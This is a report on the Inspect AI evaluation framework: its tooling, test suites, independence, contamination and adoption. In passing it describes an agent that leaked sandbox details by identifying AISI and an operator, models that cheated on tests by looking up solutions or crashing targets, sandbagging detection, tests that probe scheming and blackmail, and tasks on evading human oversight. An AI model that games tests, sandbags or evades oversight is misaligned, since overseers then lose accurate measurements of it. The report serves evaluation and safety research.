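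AISI released Transect, which builds on Scout, in October 2026. The tester first defines the categories of behaviour, such as debugging or designing an experiment, that matter for a family of tests, and chooses the model that will do the labelling (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). Transect then puts the labels on one timeline with the token counts, the messages from human operators and the work the agent handed to its helpers. A reader can click from any label to the passage it describes.

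Their demonstration used an AI research test that other researchers had run. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 received a brief drawn from a finished but unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write its own paper. Its task was to find a way to detect changes in incoming data that make a model less accurate, without flagging harmless changes. A human operator helped with technical problems over a chat service but did not direct the research. The main agent launched helper agents 79 times. The system produced almost 13 million tokens, roughly equivalent to the text of a hundred novels, and 89 per cent of them came from the helpers.

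The timeline showed that the agent did far more writing than coming up with ideas. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". Drafting and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work, while devising a solution took about 22,000. Pilditch and colleagues also looked up the references in three public registries and could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. A missing entry does not prove that a reference is invented.

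These results are suggestive, but they come from only one run. The labels came from Claude Opus 4.7, the model that had done the work. It labelled each output five times and gave the same answer every time for about 82 per cent of them, so it was fairly consistent, but the demonstration had no human labels to check its accuracy against. Each output could have only one main label, so a hypothesis that occurred to the agent in the middle of debugging may be missing from the labels. Pilditch and colleagues add that the scaffold may have supported scientific work badly, or that some reasoning may never have reached the transcript.

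Two teams analysing transcripts from the same run can reach different conclusions if they pick different judge models or define "hypothesising" differently. Transect sensibly stores the categories, prompts and answers behind each label, so that a critic can dispute a particular decision. This does not settle which categories are right, and for AI research there may be no agreed answer for some time.

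### The infrastructure around Inspect

A researcher can install Inspect on a laptop with one command. Testing whether an agent can attack a network of machines requires a good deal more, and in June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook to describe the rest. AISI divides the infrastructure into five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the testing framework, mainly Inspect.
- **Isolate** covers running the tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work.
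- **Connect** sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets the institute audit the calls and control the cost.
- **Run** is the platform on which researchers work, with its machines, data and computing power.
- **Scale** provides enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

The Playbook gives guidance on each layer and links to the code where AISI has published it. A researcher can use a single part, or a new institute can use the whole Playbook as a plan. AISI says that every serious testing team has had to develop much of this work from scratch, and that documentation is rare. A country with a small budget could save a lot of time by starting with the Playbook.

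The parts are less portable than Inspect itself. One lets testers run many sandboxes on a cluster of computers managed with Kubernetes, a program for operating containers at scale. AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* explains that the institute designed this code around its own infrastructure and that other organisations may have to adapt it. The published code gives them a starting point, but they still need engineers who can run a cluster.

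Isolation is also hard for AISI itself. In April 2026 the institute reported an experiment that placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such leaks affect measurement as well as security, because a model that detects it is in a government test may behave differently there, and its score would then be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

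### How Inspect compares with other frameworks

Most of Inspect's many competitors were built for a somewhat different job. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which researchers have long used for academic benchmarks. VIPS, an engineering-education site, recommended it for that purpose in a 2026 guide to Inspect and its alternatives. For a multiple-choice question, the harness can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write an answer. Inspect normally has the model write the letter of its choice. A model may favour the right answer but state it badly, so the two methods can produce different scores from the same questions. Comparing probabilities works well for open-weight models, but many commercial services do not provide those probabilities.

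OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers many Chinese and English benchmarks and publishes leaderboards. It is a second example of evaluation software that a state-backed body built and others use, which supports the first premise. But the laboratory also trains the Intern models, so OpenCompass is not an independent measure of those.

The tool most similar to Inspect is Vivaria, which METR built for testing agents on long tasks. Like Inspect, it ran agents in containers and recorded what they did. METR has since moved to Inspect, and Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, told AISI that Inspect is central to the organisation's evaluations. METR has also built its own open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect for larger runs. Apollo Research replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because of Inspect's secure sandboxes. Both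 organisations test agents professionally and already had working software, so their decisions are better evidence of Inspect's quality than download counts. However, AISI published both accounts itself, and it probably would not have published one from an organisation that tried Inspect and returned to its old tools.

Newer frameworks often work with Inspect instead of replacing it. AISI's list of extensions includes Petri, Anthropic's program for testing hypotheses about a model's alignment, and OpenBench, from the chip company Groq. Another extension imports tests from Harbor, a framework for agents, including Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Other companies' analysis tools can also read Inspect's logs. Transluce's *Inspect* describes how to import the logs into Docent, a program for searching and summarising transcripts. The log format might well remain in use even if Inspect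 lost its popularity.

NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator overlaps with Inspect more directly. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the scores and sorts failures into categories so that testers can separate model errors from infrastructure errors. No published material includes a controlled comparison in which the same model, tasks and scaffold run in both frameworks. Such a comparison would be fairly cheap to run and would show how much the software alone affects a score.

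### What is still changing

Inspect's basic design looks settled. Separating the dataset, solver and scorer lets testers change one while keeping the others fixed, and the statistics for repeated runs are standard. But the details are still changing quickly. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven versions between 6 and 31 October, four of which can break existing code.

Some of these changes affect scores. One update that month fixed two scorers that could give full marks when the expected answer had become an empty string. Another changed the order of text and images in certain prompts, and AISI warned that the results of older tests might change if they were rerun. A third stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording, which was a serious fault because the record is Inspect's main attraction. Frequent repairs are a good sign in a young program, and it is better still that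 they are public, since a developer that finds such a fault in its private tools need not tell anyone. But a reference procedure would have to name an exact version of Inspect, and someone would have to rerun the tests behind the reference scores whenever that version changed.

The first premise holds for a minimum standard. Inspect is sound enough to run a common procedure and detailed enough for an outsider to check a headline result, and two experienced testing organisations preferred it to their own software. The evidence is weaker for a standard at the frontier. Sandboxes still need regular security fixes, and the methods for reading very long transcripts have had little validation. No outsider knows what the largest developers use internally, so it remains a reasonable guess that Inspect is as good as their own tools for frontier testing.

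A test can be flawed even when the software runs it correctly. Inspect's tutorial shows how to run HellaSwag, a popular multiple-choice benchmark of common sense. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built with Inspect, that checks multiple-choice questions against nineteen rules for writing exams. The tool flagged every HellaSwag question for breaking at least two of them.

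## Shared task suites and who writes the tests

Inspect runs any test a tester gives it, so good software doesn't make the tests independent. The second premise of the case for public tools is that the tests don't come from the developers whose models they measure. The natural place to check this is Inspect Evals, the main public collection of tests for Inspect.

### How Inspect Evals grew

The Inspect Evals collection began in May 2024 as a few examples to go with the framework. AISI relaunched it as a separate project that November with the London non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presented dozens of tests in areas such as coding, cybersecurity and general knowledge. He wrote that organisations had until then mostly kept their own versions of the same tests, which meant duplicated work and little peer review.

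Inspect Evals had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026, when they contained over 200 tasks. UK AISI's *Evals*, a wider catalogue from June 2026, has about 220 entries, roughly 130 from Inspect Evals and the rest from the Harbor extension for agent tests. That count overstates the variety, since SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI test made from paid freelance programming jobs, appears four times in different versions.

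### Who designed the tests

Volunteers wrote much of the Inspect code, but for independence the person who matters is whoever chose the tasks and the scoring rules. A small sample from the catalogue shows the range:

| Designer | Test | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| University | Cybench (Stanford) | Challenges from hacking competitions |
| University | MMLU (Berkeley and others) | Exam questions in 57 subjects |
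| Developer | PaperBench (OpenAI) | Replicating machine-learning papers |
| Developer | CyberSecEval (Meta) | Several cybersecurity risks |
| Developer | Agentic Misalignment (Anthropic) | Blackmail and similar behaviour in a fictional company |
| Non-profit | LAB-Bench (FutureHouse) | Biology research |
| Non-profit | 3CB (Apart Research) | Hacking by AI agents |
| Government | O-NET (Thailand) | The national school-leaving exam |
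| Government and company | AgentHarm (AISI and Gray Swan AI) | Willingness to carry out harmful tasks |

Developers wrote a larger share of the tests for more serious risks. The catalogue has fourteen entries on cybersecurity and six on scheming, which look for signs that a model could deceive or evade its overseers. Developers wrote at least eight of these twenty tests, and universities wrote most of the others. Meta wrote three of the cybersecurity tests and Google DeepMind wrote one. Anthropic wrote one of the scheming tests and Google DeepMind wrote three, so half of the catalogue's tests for checking whether a Google model can hide what it is doing are Google's own.

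Some tests have mixed origins. Academics wrote SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, but most testers now use SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human programmers checked in a project with OpenAI. The checking improved the test by removing unsolvable tasks, but it also gave OpenAI, a model developer, a part in deciding which tasks stayed in.

Developers already report many of the remaining tests. Allaire wrote that the launch collection included most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly publish. The criteria for adding tests also favor such tests. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, looked for tests with research citations, a credible source in a major lab or academic group, and existing results to compare against. They also tried to fill gaps in coverage. Each criterion is reasonable, but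 a test that worries developers and that no developer has run would do badly on most of them.

Developers sometimes report results on tests that others wrote. Academics designed MMLU, for example, and developers adopted it afterwards. A public version of a developer's own test is useful because anyone can run it on a competitor's model, but it has the same omissions as the original.

### How a test gets in

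Abbas and colleagues describe eight months of maintaining the collection, much of it spent copying published tests correctly. They organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first writes a plan covering the test's scope, method and scoring, which the manager and another volunteer review. The volunteer then writes the code and submits it with a report on the results. Automated checks cover the tools and scoring code, and volunteers try out each other's work on part of the data. Someone also reads the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person can complete the tasks, because a broken tool would otherwise make a capable model look weak.

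The most important check is whether a frontier model's score on the copied test is within 5 per cent of the original result. Abbas and colleagues often had to investigate larger gaps, because authors had not published settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They also found bugs in some of the original programs.

To limit costs, volunteers often run only a random part of a test, spending at most $100 or using 10 to 20 per cent of the questions. The 5 per cent margin is unreliable with so little data. If the original score is 70 per cent and the volunteer runs 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. A perfect copy would then miss a five-point margin about a quarter of the time by chance, and a copy whose true score is five points too low would pass about half the time. The volunteer would need to run roughly 320 questions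 for a perfect copy to pass 95 per cent of the time.

Even with enough questions, the volunteer can only learn from the comparison whether the copy behaves like the original, faults included. If a developer wrote the original, the public version has to match the developer's score.

Copies can also be incomplete. The catalogue's version of Cybench has 39 of the original 40 challenges. Inspect Evals lists a version of SAD, a test of how much models know about their own situation, with five of its 16 tasks. Two testers who report SAD scores may therefore have run rather different tests. The dataset behind MATH, a popular set of competition problems, went offline after a copyright complaint, according to Inspect Evals.

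The collection's scores also come from models tested in a fairly plain setup. Abbas and colleagues did not use special elicitation because the best technique differs from model to model and nobody can try them all. They accept that a plain prompt may suit some models better than others. Their choice makes sense for comparing models, but the EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so a provider could not rely on these scores to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

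### Repeated runs and close comparisons

Abbas and colleagues also worked out how many times to repeat each question. They run 100 random questions ten times each and calculate two quantities. E[σ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>] is the average variance between runs of the same question, and Var(x̄) is the variance between the questions' average scores. The number of repeats, K, is large enough when

E[σ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>] / K ≪ Var(x̄).

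Suppose that the variance between runs is 0.10 and the variance between questions is 0.12. On a test with 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points with one run of each question and 3.7 with five. More runs could never bring it below about 3.5, so after five runs the money is better spent on new questions.

Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question. Suppose that model A solves 60 of 100 questions and model B solves 50. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95 per cent interval for A's lead runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the lead could be chance. But suppose the logs show that both models solved the same 45 questions, A alone solved 15 and B alone solved five. The standard error of the average difference is then about 4.4 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 19, so A is probably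 better. The tester can only do this with results for every question, which is a good reason to ask developers for logs as well as averages.

### From a package to a register

Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. *About the Register* explains that the project made the change because tests in a single package needed conflicting versions of other software, and because thorough quality checks on every submission put contributors off. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it.

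A registered test must use Inspect, mark its tasks as Inspect expects, include a standard packaging file, and fix the versions of any outside data. These requirements are all technical, so a test could meet them while measuring nothing of interest. Most quality checks now inform users without blocking submissions, although the maintainers may add minimum standards later. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the non-profit that now runs the project accepts code changes to the older tests only from contributors it has approved. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it.

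Under the new arrangement, an update to one test can no longer break another. But a listing in the register is weak evidence of quality, and a developer can register its own test as easily as a university can. A regulator looking for a reference standard would have to choose particular tests, fix their versions and pay someone to check them. Abbas and colleagues had already warned that errors in a widely used collection could spread through the research community, and that a shared collection could leave everyone with the same blind spots.

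### How much the tests overlap

A long list of tests may cover fewer abilities than it seems to. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and collected answers from 192 models. Two of the four authors work at AISI, which published the study in August.

Item response theory comes from the design of school and psychological tests. It estimates an ability for each test-taker together with two properties of each question. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the chance that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

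P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model's ability is one unit above a question's difficulty, it passes 88 per cent of the time when a is 2, but only 62 per cent of the time when a is 0.5. A question that every model passes says nothing about which model is safer, and the researchers removed such questions before the analysis.

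Three underlying traits explained 77 per cent of the variance between models, while a single "safety" trait explained only 47 per cent. The three were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, ranked models in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.89, so running both adds little. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would get full marks on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, giving it the same average as a model that got half marks on both. Anyone who averages such tests is implicitly deciding how much an unnecessary refusal matters.

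A benchmark's name can also mislead. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rather than with the other refusal tests. Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory in Seattle, found a similar problem within WildJailbreak, whose harmful prompts mostly measured safety while its harmless ones were more closely tied to general reasoning.

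The count of three traits is less certain than the overlap. One of the statistical checks favoured two traits, and only 134 models had complete enough data for this part of the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also describe their trait names as summaries, not validated constructs.

Overlap at least makes testing cheaper. Three short tests of 25 questions each, less than 2 per cent of the full set, estimated the three traits more accurately than random selections of the same size, though the improvement for contextual harm was tiny. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues likewise found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that most of the roughly 100,000 responses that full safety suites would require add little to the ranking of models. An institute with a small budget could test many more models this way. But a developer who wanted to cheat would need to train on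 only 75 questions.

The method can also help catch sandbagging. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones is behaving oddly, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to change their behaviour under test, either on every question or only on some. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest models, they caught at least 80 per cent of the selective cases but only 35 per cent of the uniform ones. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to 94–97 per cent. These models were following a simple instruction, though, and a model trained to evade the check would probably be harder to catch.

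### Tests that institutes built

The clearest way for a public institute to get an independent test is to build one, and AISI started early. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said the institute commissioned its own capture-the-flag challenges before it adapted any public ones. It thought it understood the risks it wanted to measure better than the organisers of hacking competitions did, and competitors post their solutions online. Hundreds of people have already tried the public challenges, which gives testers a human comparison, whereas AISI had to find people to attempt its own.

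AISI's suite of short hacking tasks now has 96 challenges, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Ghanem thought even good challenges of this kind were unrealistic. They usually involve a few Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with few distractions for an attacker and no monitoring for intruders. AISI therefore moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. Ghanem suspected that few suitable ranges existed because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

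AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI relied on outside specialists for some of this work. The security company SpecterOps advertises similar ranges to other customers on its page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, which includes AISI's thanks to the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research. The test stays independent as long as AISI controls it, but it would lose much of its value if the contractor sold the same scenario to an AI developer for training.

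CAISI, the American institute, has also built tests. CAISI (2026) describes PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult challenges that CAISI selected from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI used both tests to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which compared less well with American models in that evaluation than on the benchmarks its developer had reported. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, which takes little effort and is an effective protection against the suspicion that it picked the tests after seeing the scores.

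### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before it was due to be available for download. The assessment combined a public test from a university with a private one from a government.

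The public test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, full control of the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

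The private test was "The Last Ones", with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once, while two of the strongest closed models had done so in six and seven of their ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from about 2 to 40 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative because failed attempts also count towards it.

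UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access and directed it to attack. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

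No AI developer wrote either test, so in that respect the evaluation meets the second premise. National bias is still possible, and outsiders can only partly check for it. A university in any country could use Kimi K3's weights to rerun ExploitBench on that model, but it would need AISI's help to rerun "The Last Ones". It could not reproduce the American models' scores on either test, because the institutes tested those models with safeguards off and the public versions have them on.

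### Open tests leak, closed tests need trust

When a test is public, critics can find its faults, but models can also learn its answers. In the example of the forty machines, suppose a model can solve 30 per cent of such exercises without having seen the solutions, but saw solutions to ten of the forty during training. It would solve those ten and about nine of the other thirty, for a score of 47.5 per cent. The tester could not tell from the score alone that anything was wrong.

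Models can also find answers during the test, and NIST has published figures on this from CAISI's own logs. On Cybench, at least 0.3 per cent of logs contained a success that depended on finding solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1 per cent contained one that depended on looking up later versions of the code. These rates are low, but they cannot include answers a model memorised in training, because those leave no search in the log.

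The highest rate, at least 4.8 per cent of logs, was on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which requires models to exploit a specified software flaw. In those logs, the model passed by crashing the target some other way. Keeping the test private would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the scoring rule. Privacy may even make such faults last longer, because fewer people look for them.

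Abbas and colleagues reported in 2025 that there was no standard way to use private tests. Each owner had different rules, which made it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on these tests, and the paper proposed a single trusted protocol. Testing a closed model through the developer's service also exposes a private test, because the tasks pass through the developer's computers and the institute has to rely on the developer not to keep them. An institute that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this problem.

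Evaluators have several partial remedies, all with costs:

- **Publishing a sample.** CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing data on a representative part of a test and holding back the rest. If a model scores 47.5 per cent on the public machines and 30 per cent on the private ones, the gap suggests a leak. It is only good evidence if the two sets are equally hard, and the institute has to build both.
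- **Withholding the solutions.** Evaluators can publish the tasks and give out the answers on request. But CAISI's AI tools for reading transcripts caught cheating more reliably when they had the intended solutions, so outsiders without the answers are less able to spot it.
- **Restricting the internet.** CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets models in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites. Real attackers can look things up, so a strict limit may understate what a model can do.
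- **Publishing transcripts.** After someone discovered that models could find fixes in the project histories included with SWE-bench tasks, outsiders used the public logs to see which earlier scores it had affected. The same logs show future models how to solve the tasks.
- **Replacing the tasks.** LiveBench, one of the tests in Inspect Evals, adds new questions regularly. Scores from different months are then hard to compare unless some questions stay the same. Item response theory helps, since it can put models that answered different questions on one scale, but someone has to test enough models to calibrate each new question.

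Publishing a sample of the tasks and keeping the rest private looks like the best starting point for a reference standard. Outsiders could use the public tasks to judge whether the suite is sensible and to check their own setups, while the institute could use the private ones to detect leaks. The private tasks would still need a trustworthy owner.

### How quickly tests wear out

Even a secret test becomes obsolete once models can solve nearly all of it. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. About a year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests in general may be close to saturation.

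UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a test suite becoming too easy to measure the newest models. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then uses those times to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. By May, Mythos Preview had solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. A newer version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges.

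AISI can still get a measurement from the suite, but only by restricting the models. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges, and uses a simple scaffold. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year. It also means that the published figures understate what the models can do, as AISI points out, and would mislead a regulator who took them for a maximum.

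Building longer tasks is expensive. If the doubling time stays at 4.7 months, a suite will need tasks about six times as long to stay useful for another year. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so its successor would take about 70, and several experts would have to attempt it to provide a human baseline. In May, AISI had only a few such baselines for its longest tasks. It is now developing new ranges and adding active defences to make them harder.

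Old tests remain useful for calibration as long as some open-weight model scores in the middle, as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still did on "The Last Ones" in July 2026. The second premise therefore looks sound for a minimum standard in hacking, where universities and institutes have written many tests, but developers still wrote most of the catalogue's public tests for scheming. A frontier standard needs new independent tests every year or so, and even AISI's were close to their limits by the spring.

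## Who uses Inspect and for what

The third premise is that other testers adopt the tool, because independent tests make a poor reference if only their creators run them. When AISI released Inspect in May 2024, its chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped that people around the world would test models with it and help improve it. In OpenUK's *AI Safety Institute Launches AI Model Safety Testing Tool Platform* (2024), Amanda Brock, who runs the open-technology organisation, argued that the only measure of the platform's success would be the number of companies committed to using it.

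Inspect has done well by Hogarth's measure, because specialist evaluators, public institutes and academics all build on it. Brock's measure is much harder to apply, because the companies that train the most advanced models disclose little about the testing software they use.

### What counts as using it

An organisation that "uses Inspect" might be doing any of four things. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what the organisation would lose if Inspect disappeared.

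| Degree of uptake | In the hacking example | Loss if Inspect disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Citing it | A report recommends Inspect to companies that test models | One recommendation |
| Running public benchmarks in it | A student runs Cybench from Inspect Evals on a new model | A few days spent setting up the test in other software |
| Building tests on it | An institute writes its forty machines as Inspect tasks | Weeks or months of rewriting |
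| Using the results in a release decision | A company delays a model because it solved too many of the machines | Evidence for the decision, until someone repeats the test elsewhere |

Citations are the easiest evidence of use to find and the least informative. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists UK AISI's framework, Inspect, in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry describes Inspect's features, but nobody has submitted an example of its use, and the OECD does not vet the tools it lists.

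The figure of more than 240 contributors is better evidence, though it probably counts someone who corrected a typo the same as someone who wrote a new sandbox. UK AISI's list of extensions shows more clearly who has put work into Inspect. AISI or Meridian Labs, which jointly maintain Inspect, wrote 13 of the 20 extensions listed. Six other organisations and one individual wrote the rest, and Anthropic is the only frontier developer among them.

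AISI published no download count with its contributor figure. Such a count would be hard to interpret because automated systems can download a package many times a day, while a company might download it once and use that copy for a year.

### Two evaluators that gave up their own software

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives an unusually detailed account of switching to Inspect. Apollo had spent about a year developing its own lightweight framework and had run tens of thousands of samples through it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, Apollo announced that it would retire the framework and build all its new tests in Inspect.

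Most of Apollo's reasons for using Inspect involved other evaluators. Every evaluator has to run tests at scale and keep agents contained, and Apollo thought it wasteful for each to solve these problems alone. It had also found converting its tests for partners who used different software "quite painful". It expected a common framework to make it easier for teams to discuss their methods and compare code.

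Apollo's main worry was losing control over the design. Unlike Inspect, Apollo's own program prioritized type safety, which catches certain mistakes before a program runs, such as supplying text where the code expects a number. A general-purpose program would also include features Apollo didn't need, and the extra complexity could slow its work. Outside maintainers might be slow to add the features it wanted. Converting the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

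The trial settled most of these doubts. Apollo ran into various problems but considered none fundamental. Inspect had some features that Apollo's own framework lacked, such as web browsing tools, and Apollo expected Inspect to gain others that Apollo would have needed months to build. Apollo also valued the support from Allaire's team, which often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features by the morning after Apollo asked for them. That support was a good reason for Apollo to switch, but it is a weaker one for later adopters, because a small team cannot give hundreds of organisations the same attention.

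Apollo also described Inspect as a "Schelling point", an option people choose without coordinating because each expects the others to choose it. Many independent researchers already used Inspect by default, and Apollo adopted it partly for that reason, which is sensible when choosing a common format.

METR had more to give up, because its own program, Vivaria, was already public and had its own task format, a database of results and tools for commenting on individual runs. In *Vivaria*, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and says that it is winding down new Vivaria features. It gives no reasons there, though it has compared scores from the two programs. Recommending a competitor to its own potential users is fairly strong evidence that METR thought Inspect was better.

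### Public institutes

CAISI runs its evaluations in Inspect. For its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the framework's built-in ReAct agent, a simple scaffold. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check that it had set the model up properly. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures.

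CAISI also used Inspect to build its system for detecting cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several AI reviewers read each transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI has built so much around Inspect that it would find it hard to switch to another program. DeepSeek had already released V4 when CAISI published its findings, so they could inform governments and customers but not the decision to release the model.

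Other governments have had some practice with the same methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on a joint exercise by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. UK AISI led the part on hacking, with the EU AI Office and Australia, using concepts from Inspect. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and ran it on a different program, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI). Institutes that cooperate closely have therefore not settled on one tool. UK AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect for their own evaluations, but does not name them.

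In a funding request in autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact named UK AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND as users of Inspect Evals. It had an incentive to feature its users prominently, but its description of what they did is specific enough to be useful. Before a testing exercise, they ran public benchmarks to check that they had configured a new model correctly, which is close to calibration. During the exercise, they used the benchmarks to investigate results that seemed odd. They also measured how much a new scaffold improved a model.

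The same users also reported problems to Arcadia Impact, which collected detailed responses from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Some did not trust the collection's versions of the tests and ran their own quality checks, duplicating work that a shared collection is meant to save. Changing a scorer or a sandbox often meant editing the source code. Updates to other software could break a test or, worse, change its behaviour without anyone noticing. Even so, a member of UK AISI's staff said that CAISI based its own version of Cybench on the public one, so the shared code was at least better than starting from scratch.

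### Researchers

Many academic users choose Inspect because it saves them work. Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker on it to make it easy for others to add new tasks and scoring rules, and partly to encourage wider use of the framework. They note that AstaBench, which tests AI agents on scientific research, had also adopted Inspect.

Inspect also has users in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers. The laboratory ran the tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in OpenCompass, the program it supports, and used Inspect for two tests of agents, GAIA and USACO. This suggests that even an institution with its own framework may adopt a foreign government's program for the tasks that program handles best. The laboratory had developed none of the 18 models,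 so it was using Inspect as an outside evaluator.

A common framework also helps researchers change one thing while keeping everything else the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines how the amount of computing power a model uses while working affects its results. The researchers ran six frontier models on five benchmarks under two feedback conditions, with five separate attempts at each task. All the models used the same ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect, so the researchers could compare them without differences in scaffold affecting the results.

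### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic is the clearest example of a leading developer using Inspect. In October 2025 it released Petri, a program for finding misaligned behaviour, which The Decoder reported was based on Inspect. In Petri, an "auditor" model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a "judge" model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri* describes the first large trial, in which researchers tested 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions.

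Anthropic says that Petri, which is built on Inspect, has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. These assessments contribute to the company's published judgements about risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, reports pre-deployment evaluations and concludes that the model has no new concerning alignment properties. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight Petri's results carried in any particular decision.

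AISI in turn adopted Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. This is awkward for independence, because a public institute was using a developer's program to look for faults in developers' models. Anthropic seems to have seen the problem, and has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that the program will remain independent of any AI company and others will trust its results. Meridian can now change what Petri tests for, although much of the original design is still Anthropic's.

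The evidence about other developers is less direct. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* contains four Google DeepMind tasks that test whether a model can reason about human oversight and get around it. Anyone can now run these tasks in Inspect, but this does not show which software Google uses to test Gemini models before release.

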